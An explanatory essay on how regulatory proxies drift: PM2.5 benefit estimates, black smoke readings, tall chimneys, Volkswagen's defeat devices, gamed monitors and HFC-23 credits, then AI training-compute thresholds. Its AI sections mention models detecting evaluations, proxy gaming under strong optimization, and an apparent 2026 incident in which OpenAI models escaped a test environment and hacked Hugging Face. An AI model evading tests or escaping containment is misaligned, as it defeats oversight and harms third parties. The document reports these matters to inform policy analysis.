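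The proposal to treat air below the legal limit separately is harder to defend. EPA describes the limit as the widely understood divide between clean and unacceptable air, but its officials chose the number by weighing uncertain evidence and have changed it twice since 1997. A 2017 study of about 61 million older Americans by Qian Di and colleagues found that deaths rose by 7.3 percent for each additional 10 micrograms of PM2.5 overall, and by 13.6 percent where the concentration was below 12. If EPA had persuaded the D.C. Circuit to throw out the limit of 9.0, air at 11 micrograms would have met the standard again, and under this proposal the deaths it causes might have dropped out of the analysis. The legal limit would then determine which harm is counted, even though the estimate of harm is supposed to inform people about the limit.

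Critics worry most that benefits will be easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), a report from US public radio, quotes the law professor Richard Revesz making this argument. EPA's press secretary replied that the agency still considers health but doesn't put a dollar value on it. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, thinks this is probably legal because the courts have never told EPA how to weigh benefits, and he notes that some rules on hazardous air pollutants have not used dollar figures either. But he thinks a sophisticated comparison needs dollar values for both costs and benefits.

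The missing figure hardly matters for the turbine rules, because their yearly effect on nitrogen oxides ranged from an extra 88 tons to a cut of 296 tons, which is tiny for a country the size of the United States. EPA expected the rules to save companies between $34 million and $87 million over eight years. The precedent matters more, because *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that EPA seems likely to overlook health in much larger decisions, including the one on PM2.5.

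Outsiders have started to supply the missing numbers. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that a set of finished and proposed vehicle and power plant rollbacks would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. It also estimated that the health benefits lost from the power plant rollback alone would be more than double the savings EPA had claimed. Both results depend on forecasts of electricity demand and car sales decades ahead, so the true figures could be quite different.

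Patterson spent years building a laboratory that could challenge Kehoe's numbers. The analysts at Resources for the Future produced their estimate in only months, because EPA had published its software for estimating health benefits, and decades of monitoring data and health studies were available to anyone. Their estimate doesn't oblige EPA to change its analysis, but the agency can no longer keep a figure out of the debate by declining to calculate it, at least while the monitors keep running and the data stay public.

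## How do proxies drift once they become targets?

The arguments over PM2.5 are mostly about which number to use and where to set the limit. But even a well-chosen number can become a worse proxy after a regulator adopts it. People who face penalties look for ways to improve the number, and the conditions under which scientists calibrated it change.

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. He was writing about the money supply, whose fairly steady relation to incomes and interest rates broke down around the time the Bank began to rely on it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

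Strathern's version is too strong. An instrument's reading depends on the harm but also on other things, such as where the instrument stands and when it is switched on. Someone who has to lower the reading will tend to do whatever costs least. If a dust filter costs £1 million and moving the monitor upwind costs £1,000, they will probably move the monitor unless somebody is checking. But if the cheapest way to lower the reading is to reduce the harm, the measure can remain a good one for years after it becomes a target. US refiners could do little to meet a limit on grams of lead per gallon except add less lead.

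*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't write down exactly what they want when they train an AI model, so the training objective is always a proxy. It argues that a model may behave roughly as intended while optimization is limited, but that under strong enough optimization the developer's real goal can suffer as the proxy score rises, and nobody can locate the turning point in advance. It concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Pollution control can't really test the claim about strong optimization, because factory owners usually stop lowering a reading once it is under the limit. But in several pollution cases, regulators discovered only afterwards, with a second instrument, that their proxy had failed.

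Goodhart's law explains only some of this drift, because a proxy can also drift when nobody is trying to game it. At least five processes have made environmental measures less reliable, and a remedy for one often does not fix another.

### The mixture changes: black smoke after coal

For decades British officials measured airborne particles by how dark a stain they left on paper. *Assessment of Smoke Stains*, a manual from the UK environment department (Defra), describes the method. A sampler draws air through a white filter. A technician then shines a lamp on the stain and measures the reflected light on a scale from 100 for clean paper to 0 for black. A standard curve converts this reading into micrograms of smoke per cubic metre.

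Scientists had calibrated the method on smoke from household coal fires. This was sensible in the 1950s and 1960s, when most dark smoke in British cities came from coal, and a stain twice as dark meant roughly twice as much smoke. Then households gave up coal and diesel traffic grew. By the early 1990s, diesel vehicles accounted for 87 percent of black smoke emissions in London, according to *Diesel Vehicle Emissions and Urban Air Quality* (1993), a report by the government-appointed experts of the Quality of Urban Air Review Group.

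Diesel soot is much blacker than coal smoke. The Quality of Urban Air Review Group gives each fuel a soiling factor, its blackening power per gram relative to coal: 1 for coal, 3.0 for diesel and 0.43 for petrol. Suppose the air in a street held 60 micrograms of coal smoke per cubic metre in 1960 and 20 micrograms of diesel smoke in 1990. The method gives 60 × 1 = 60 for 1960 and 20 × 3.0 = 60 for 1990, so a two-thirds fall in the mass of smoke would not show up. If the 20 micrograms were petrol smoke instead, the result would be 8.6.

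The same factor changes the national totals. British vehicles burned 10.7 million tonnes of diesel in 1991 and emitted about 0.6 percent of that weight, or 64,000 tonnes, as smoke. Multiplying by 3.0 gives 192,000 tonnes of "black smoke", a figure adjusted for blackness rather than a physical mass. Petrol vehicles emitted 36,000 tonnes of smoke, which counts as 15,000 tonnes of black smoke. Diesel's share of vehicle smoke was therefore 64 percent by weight and 93 percent by blackness.

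Nobody had cheated, but officials were slow to quantify the problem. Researchers had shown by 1982 that the readings no longer matched the total mass of particles. Yet in April 1990 a minister told Parliament that the government had no information on how soiling by diesel smoke compared with soiling by coal smoke, according to the Hansard record *Smoke emissions*.

Britain responded by weighing the particles. It moved to PM10 during the 1990s and closed most of its black smoke network in 2005. That fixed the measurement of mass, but mass was also a proxy for damage to health. Heal and Quincey (2012), in *The relationship between black carbon concentration and black smoke*, note that many health studies found black smoke at least as good as PM10 or PM2.5 at predicting illness and death. Darkness is a fair measure of soot from burning fuel, which may do more harm per gram than the average particle.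 Black smoke may therefore have remained a useful measure of harm even after it became a bad measure of mass.

Heal and Quincey also found a way to estimate black carbon, the light-absorbing part of soot, from decades of archived black smoke readings. They compared the two measures at five British sites that had run both instruments side by side. At low levels, the black carbon concentration was about 0.27 times the black smoke value, though the conversion becomes less certain for the darkest filters.

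### The harm moves: tall chimneys

When the US air standards took effect in the early 1970s, coal power stations could comply by cutting their sulphur dioxide or by releasing it higher up. The monitors were at ground level, often near the plant. In the simplest model of a smoke plume, the highest concentration at ground level depends on the emissions, the wind and the height of release:

peak concentration ∝ emissions ÷ (wind speed × height²)

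Doubling the height therefore cuts the peak by three quarters even if the plant emits just as much. The gas travels further and has more time to turn into fine particles and acid rain.

Power companies built taller chimneys. The United States had two chimneys taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985, according to *Air Quality* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. More than a third of those operating in 2010 were in five states along the Ohio River valley, where the prevailing winds blow towards the north-east. The local readings were accurate, but they missed the pollution that the wind carried elsewhere.

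In 1977 Congress tried to remove the incentive by stopping states from giving a plant credit for chimney height beyond "good engineering practice", which is roughly the height needed to keep nearby buildings from dragging the plume to the ground. The usual formula is the height of the nearest large building plus 1.5 times its height or width, whichever is less. A plant with a wide building 250 feet high gets 250 + 375 = 625 feet. The law still allows it to build an 800-foot chimney, but the state must set its emission limit as though the chimney were 625 feet tall. Counting the full height would have let the plant emit about 64 percent more for the same predicted peak concentration at ground level, since (800 ÷ 625)² is 1.64, ignoring the extra lift that hot gas gives the plume.

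This was a weak remedy. EPA did not finish its regulations until 1985, and companies kept building tall chimneys through the early 1980s. Congress adopted a better remedy in 1990, when it capped the total sulphur dioxide from power plants, aiming to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Building a taller chimney does not help a company meet a cap on tons. Power plant emissions fell from about 17 million tons in 1980 to about 5 million in 2010.

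The atmospheric scientists and officials consulted for the GAO report could not isolate how much of the pollution crossing state lines was due to chimney height, because temperature, exit speed and weather also matter. According to the report, the number of new tall chimneys rose again after 2006, mostly because plants installing scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide, needed new chimneys to handle cooler, wetter gas. Anyone still using tall chimneys as a sign of evasion would have mistaken many plants that were reducing their pollution for evaders. Still, 56 percent of the boilers attached to tall chimneys had no scrubber in 2010.

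### The test is recognized: Volkswagen and the six-day calendar

Car regulators measure exhaust in a laboratory, where a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers. The fixed conditions make the results repeatable, but they also make the test easy for a car's software to detect. Volkswagen's diesel software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched a test, the car ran its full emission controls. On the road it emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

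A small team at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2013 by putting portable instruments in the boots of three diesel cars and driving them around California and as far as Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW stayed near or below the limit on most routes. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, and admitted the deception in September 2015 only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

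Regulators had some warning. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution cautioned that the European truck test, which ran an engine through 13 steady settings on a bench, "will not provide a reliable indication" of road emissions from engines with electronic controls. The Quality of Urban Air Review Group repeated the warning in 1993. In 1998 the makers of about 1.3 million US truck engines settled charges that their engines passed the official test but switched to a dirtier, fuel-saving mode on the highway.

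In Europe, manufacturers could produce most of the gap between laboratory and road emissions without software that detected the test. Between 2000 and 2014 the limit on nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars fell 84 percent, from 0.50 to 0.08 grams per kilometre. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that commissioned the West Virginia tests, estimated that emissions on the road fell only 40 percent, from about 1.0 to 0.6 grams. The average new diesel went from emitting twice its limit on the road to about seven times. The official test lasted 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration in a warm laboratory, and manufacturers designed their emission controls to work well in those conditions. Some also reduced the exhaust treatment in cold weather, arguing that this protected the engine.

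Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments. Traffic and weather vary between drives, which makes the test harder for a car's software to recognize but also harder to repeat. The EU therefore let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first, then lowered this to about 1.5 times from 2020. Roadside sensors have since recorded much lower nitrogen oxides from diesel cars approved under the new test, though it still excludes some hard driving and extreme temperatures. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their code deliberately, whereas an AI model may develop evaluation awareness without anyone intending it.

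A whole county can also respond to a test. To save money, EPA lets many particle monitors run only one day in six, and it publishes the calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution near these sites was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's recent readings had been close to the legal limit. There was no gap near monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared after monitors closed.

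The results don't show exactly who arranged this, but Zou found that local governments were 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to cut back on polluting activities. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and can presumably shift some of their work. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 a.m. and measured the whole column of air, so 1.6 percent is only a rough guide to what people breathed over a full day.

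The obvious remedy is to monitor every day. Running a site daily costs about $41,000 a year, against $21,000 for one day in six, so the one-in-six schedule saves roughly $12 million a year nationwide. Zou cites an estimate that failing the air standards costs US manufacturers about $20 billion a year in lost productivity. With so much at stake for companies and so little spent on monitoring, some gaming was likely. At the recent pace, it would take until 2035 for the whole PM2.5 network to monitor continuously.

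### The report is altered: auditors in Gujarat and monitors in China

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor to visit three times a year and measure their emissions. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The fee was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

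Engineers also rechecked a sample of plants still under the old system. The plants' auditors had reported only 7 percent of them as over the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

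Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. This is unusually good evidence that fixing a measure can reduce the harm. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the parts of the package together, so they could not tell which part caused the improvements. Gujarat changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

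China used automated reporting to address a similar problem. City governments collected their own air readings, and their leaders' promotions depended partly on the results. From 2012, the central government had stations send readings directly to a national system in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported PM10 just before and after the switch at 654 stations. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 percent and stayed higher, while satellite measurements of haze showed no jump.

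The PM10 instruments were the same before and after, so new equipment can't explain the jump. The government also raised the minimum number of hours that count as a full day of data from 12 to 20. Some of the jump may have come from that rule, although leaving out the dirtiest hours was one of the ways to cheat. Greenstone and colleagues found significant under-reporting in 33 of 74 cities, with the worst in poorer and more polluted places. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch, so residents had probably been protecting themselves too little.

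Automation made it harder to edit the figures, but officials could still tamper with the air going into the sensors. Some sprayed water around them, and in Xi'an officials were caught stuffing cotton into the samplers. In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired and paid six private companies to run them.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that city governments then began giving other contracts to the company that ran their monitors. The chance that a city had given the company such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5 percent. After a city signed one, its stations reported cleaner air but the satellites detected no change, and officials penalized fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. Fisman and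 colleagues estimate that collusion with the company undid between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's benefit in these cities. The estimate is rough, but it implies that little of the benefit was left.

American officials can alter a pollution record by leaving gaps in it. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 US monitors tended to be off when local governments forecast bad air. They found clusters of such monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Bad weather or overworked staff might explain a few missing samples, but they are unlikely to explain gaps that coincide with pollution forecasts in so many places.

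### The rule outlives its conditions: the 20:30 sewage standard

In 1912 Britain's Royal Commission on Sewage Disposal recommended a standard for treated sewage that engineers still call 20:30. Each litre could contain at most 30 milligrams of suspended solids and have an oxygen demand of at most 20 milligrams. To measure oxygen demand, a chemist seals a sample in a bottle for five days and records how much oxygen the bacteria use as they break down the waste. If bacteria use too much oxygen in a river, fish suffocate.

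The Commission had surveyed rivers and concluded that trouble was likely once their oxygen demand exceeded 4 milligrams per litre. It worked backwards from there, assuming that a clean river with a demand of 2 would dilute each litre of sewage with at least eight litres of water:

demand after mixing = (dilution × demand upstream + demand of sewage) ÷ (dilution + 1)

With eight litres of river water, this gives (8 × 2 + 20) ÷ 9 = 4.0, exactly the limit. With only one litre, it gives (1 × 2 + 20) ÷ 2 = 11, and the Commission classed a river at 10 as "bad".

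The Commission said plainly that authorities should adjust the standard to the dilution available. But 20:30 was easy to remember and write into a permit, and river authorities came to treat it as the normal requirement for inland sewage works. Towns grew and took more water out of the rivers, so in dry summers some rivers were mostly treated sewage. British engineers also took the standard to hot countries where rivers nearly dry up for part of the year. With so little water to dilute its discharge, a sewage works could meet 20:30 every day and still kill the life in the river below it.

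A popular explanation for the test's five-day length is that no British river takes longer to reach the sea. Bacteria that turn ammonia into nitrate often become active after the five days, so the test could miss much of the oxygen they use. The standard also set no separate limit on ammonia, which is poisonous to fish.

From the 1970s, British water authorities calculated discharge limits from each river's flow and the quality they wanted downstream, often with a separate limit for ammonia. This restored the Commission's original reasoning. The effect on rivers is hard to judge because around 1980 authorities also relaxed many permits that sewage works were failing to meet, which raised compliance without making the water cleaner. Rivers improved more clearly after 1990, when the newly privatized water companies spent heavily on treatment.

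### The rule rewards the wrong act: credits for HFC-23

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and factories can burn it cheaply. Governments compare greenhouse gases by their *global warming potential*, the warming caused by one tonne of a gas over a period, usually 100 years, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism let factories in developing countries sell credits for cutting emissions. It used a value of 11,700 for HFC-23, so each tonne a factory destroyed earned 11,700 credits.

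Suppose a factory makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant and 30 tonnes of the waste gas HFC-23, a ratio of 3 percent. Burning the HFC-23 costs roughly €70,000 and earns 351,000 credits, worth about €3.5 million at €10 each. The legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. Tuning the process to produce half as much HFC-23 would also halve the income from credits.

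The UN had foreseen some of this, so it admitted only existing factories and capped both the refrigerant production and the proportion of waste gas that could earn credits. Some factories then appeared to produce waste gas up to the cap when they could earn credits for it, and less when they could not. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that factories in Russia, under a related scheme, had produced waste gas at unprecedented rates after the authorities removed a similar cap.

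The trouble came from paying the same price for every tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, when one kind cost only about 20 cents to avoid, and from paying for the destruction of gas when the aim was to have less of it in the air. Global warming potential was not really to blame. It was good enough for comparing gases, and although scientists have revised the figure for HFC-23 several times, to between 12,000 and 14,800, no plausible value would have removed the incentive.

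The EU, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits in 2013. Since 2020 an amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required its members to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, without paying them by the tonne. Global emissions fell in the late 2000s, so the credits had probably helped while they lasted. But in 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues estimated from atmospheric measurements that emissions had reached about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest on record. Official reports from China and India had implied a steep fall. Refusing the credits had stopped the wasteful payments but had not ensured that factories kept burning the gas.

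### Real reductions behind flawed numbers

Pollution often fell a great deal while regulators were using flawed measures, so these cases don't show that targets are useless. Defra estimates that British emissions of black smoke fell by 77 percent between 1970 and 2000, from 1,087,000 to 246,000 tonnes. Emissions of PM10, the measure that replaced it, fell by 68 percent, from 546,000 to 172,000 tonnes. Both measures show an improvement, though they differ on its size. The two estimates are not independent, since both rely on records of fuel use, but the main cause was clearly that people burned far less coal.

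Other flawed measures also accompanied real improvements. European diesel cars got cleaner on the road, but by less than half as much as the limits implied. Satellite measurements of haze over Chinese cities fell from 2011 to 2016, while reported PM10 rose when monitoring was automated. The air was improving even though the official figures seemed to get worse. These cases don't prove that the targets caused the improvements. British households, for example, were already switching to gas and electricity.

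The record suggests that a rough measure is good enough while large, cheap reductions are available. People could tell that a city without coal fires was cleaner without using a precise instrument. Measures seem to fail more often as limits tighten and honest compliance gets expensive. Between 2000 and 2014, the limit on emissions from European diesels became about six times stricter, and the ratio of road emissions to the limit more than tripled.

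### When drift defeats the rule

A large error in a proxy may do little damage if it stays the same. Black smoke readings could be three times too high for diesel soot and still rank two London streets correctly in 1990, because diesel dominated both. But they would badly mislead anyone comparing 1990 with 1960. A regulator should therefore worry less about how far a proxy is from a better measurement than about whether that gap is changing or differs between the places or companies being compared.

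The gap matters most near the limit, where a small error can change the legal result. It averages only 1.6 percent across all US sites on the six-day calendar, but suppose a county's true average is 15.8 micrograms per cubic metre against a limit of 15. If its ground readings are 7 percent lower on monitored days, its official average is 14.7 and it passes. Readings that cluster just below a limit are another warning sign, though factories that report honestly may also do only as much as the law requires. In Gujarat, ruling out that explanation took a second set of measurements.

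Regulators can look for some kinds of drift before they have any data by listing the ways a company could improve its number and estimating what each would cost. A bag of cotton costs less than a dust filter, and a credit worth €10 for work that costs 20 cents gives people a reason to create more of that work. Regulators can also write down the conditions a rule depends on, as the Royal Commission did with its eight litres of river water, and require someone to check them every few years, because if those conditions no longer hold, even perfect compliance is weak evidence that the harm is under control.

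People discovered most of these failures through a second measurement that the regulated party did not control and had little reason to manipulate. Chinese officials were not promoted on the basis of satellite readings, and Volkswagen had not designed its cars to have their emissions measured on a drive to Seattle. A second measure tends to lose this advantage once it becomes a target too. Regulators therefore need some checks that carry no automatic reward or penalty, and they need to keep funding them even in years when no problems turn up.

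## Is training compute still a good proxy for AI hazard?

Training compute thresholds are the closest thing in AI law to the limit on grams of lead per gallon of gasoline. Both apply near the start of the chain of events that can lead to harm, and officials can check both at a small number of places.

Legislators who want to regulate only the most powerful AI models need a way to identify them. Training compute is useful for this because developers have to book chips in advance, so they can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. Two engineers with the same records will get about the same count, and outsiders can sometimes check it. Unlike test results, the count isn't affected if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups.

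### Counting the operations

A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

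6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP)

That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a quarter of California's threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the California threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens.

Someone who knows the hardware can get the same answer without knowing anything about the model. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 70 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but manages 40 percent of that in practice. Seventy days is about 6 million seconds, so the total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6 million, which is again 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

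The estimate is easy to get wrong, though. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. Chips also do about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers, and California's law counts every operation the same regardless of precision.

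### The legal thresholds

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations dates from October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report any training run above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators were using the number. According to the Center for Data Innovation, three US states and the EU have laws on the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who can change it |
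|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, then duties to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The Commission, with no fixed schedule |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A published report before release and incident reports, plus a safety framework if the developer's revenue is over $500 million | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology from 2027 |
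| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers | The legislature |

New York's act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a third state law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many business users. California's *SB 53* instead makes the threshold part of its definition of a "frontier model", so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations doesn't qualify, however capable it is. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

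California's legislators knew that the new law's compute threshold would become outdated. According to the Carnegie Endowment's analysis (2025), this is why the law requires the Department of Technology to report each year on whether to update the definitions. The department can only recommend changes, so a new threshold would still need a new law.

### From operations to danger

A compute threshold depends on a chain of assumptions, and the later links are weaker than the early ones.

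Using training compute as a proxy for hazard assumes that more compute produces a more capable model, and that a more capable model has more dangerous capabilities. The first assumption is one of the best-supported regularities in AI research, provided the training method stays the same. The second is often true, since a model that can find and repair a flaw in a hospital's software can usually help someone exploit it. But the amount of compute needed for dangerous capabilities varies a lot by subject. Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general one.

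Last, using training compute as a proxy assumes that a model with dangerous capabilities is a hazard in practice, but that also depends on its safeguards, its tools and who can use it. For example, the Carnegie Endowment points out that DeepSeek's latest models in 2025 were below California's compute threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

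Even the first assumption fails once training methods change, and they have been changing quickly. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, which is below even the EU threshold. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which puts the December 2026 figure between 6 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²⁵.

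In November 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Epoch's estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. They found less than a 100-fold gain in small experiments and earlier papers. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a hypothetical technique that saves 10 percent in a run of 10²⁰ operations and makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient.

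Small developers probably gain less from new methods than the headline rate suggests, which is reassuring. But a single conversion factor would not correct the threshold, because the right factor depends on who is training the model and at what scale.

### Capability that the count leaves out

Training now has a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a score steers it towards better answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. California includes the computing operations from this stage in its total, but an operation spent practising on software flaws may add far more to a model's hacking ability than one spent reading web pages. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, GPT-4.5,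 which OpenAI described as its largest model at its release in early 2025, scores 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3, which had weaker initial training but relied heavily on reinforcement learning, scores 149.

Training compute doesn't include the computation done when a model is used. The model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token. If a user allows it 100,000 tokens of reasoning per answer instead of 1,000, each answer takes a hundred times as much computation and is often better, but the training total is still 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

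Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation). Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ operations, well below every general threshold, but the model may learn much of the larger one's skill. New York's act originally covered distilled models. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a version that covered smaller models costing at least $5 million to build. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 removed the provision on distilled models and adopted California's wording.

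Modified models are even harder to catch this way. Someone who downloads the model with 200 billion parameters and retrains it on 100 million tokens to remove its safeguards needs about 10²⁰ operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here, a third is 8 × 10²⁴ operations, tens of thousands of times more than the retraining needs.

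### What McCandlish disclosed

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so until recently much of this argument rested on outside estimates. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He added that many used "considerably less". According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, McCandlish confirmed that the totals included reinforcement learning.

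California also counts reinforcement learning, so most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53, even though one of the world's leading developers made them. The law still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold, but Anthropic must publish a report before releasing a new model only if that model is above the threshold.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He had earlier guessed that the smaller Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ low-precision operations, but lowered that guess after the disclosure. He had worked from chip speeds and prices, as an inspector might, and wrongly put the models above the legal threshold. Compute is easy to count with the company's records, but outsiders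 without them can easily be wrong by a factor of three or more.

McCandlish also mentioned the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, paraphrases him as saying that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the compute threshold alone. The report gives no compute figure for the OpenAI models and adds that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so his statement is weak evidence that those models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

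There are other plausible reasons why the law did not apply. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", a phrase that could refer to the seriousness of the incident. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the law did not apply partly because the models involved were unreleased. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. Lowering the compute threshold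 would not change an injury test or a rule about unreleased models.

The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements, some of which would slow AI development by monitoring every data centre large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN worries that if leading models need less than 10²⁶ operations, data centres too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train a dangerous model, if they can't already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered in 2026 are about three times as efficient. A developer using those methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5, and more to match its successors. Both of Nesov's numbers are guesses, but his reply is reasonable. Given the disclosure, monitoring large data centres would still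 be useful, but for less time.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

According to IT之家, Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. He also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

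David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold on November 30, four days before McCandlish's post. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that it would cover smaller firms with less capable models. Rich companies can more easily absorb compliance costs, so a rule meant for safety could protect them from competition. The article puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶, that comparison overstates the gap for many advanced models.

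Sacks's worry about cost will become more serious. *Boiler wrecks, tainted meat and other red flags* (2026) cites a projection that the price of a run of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If cost is proportional to compute, the price of a run of 10²⁵ operations would fall from about $15 million to $3 million, which many small companies could afford.

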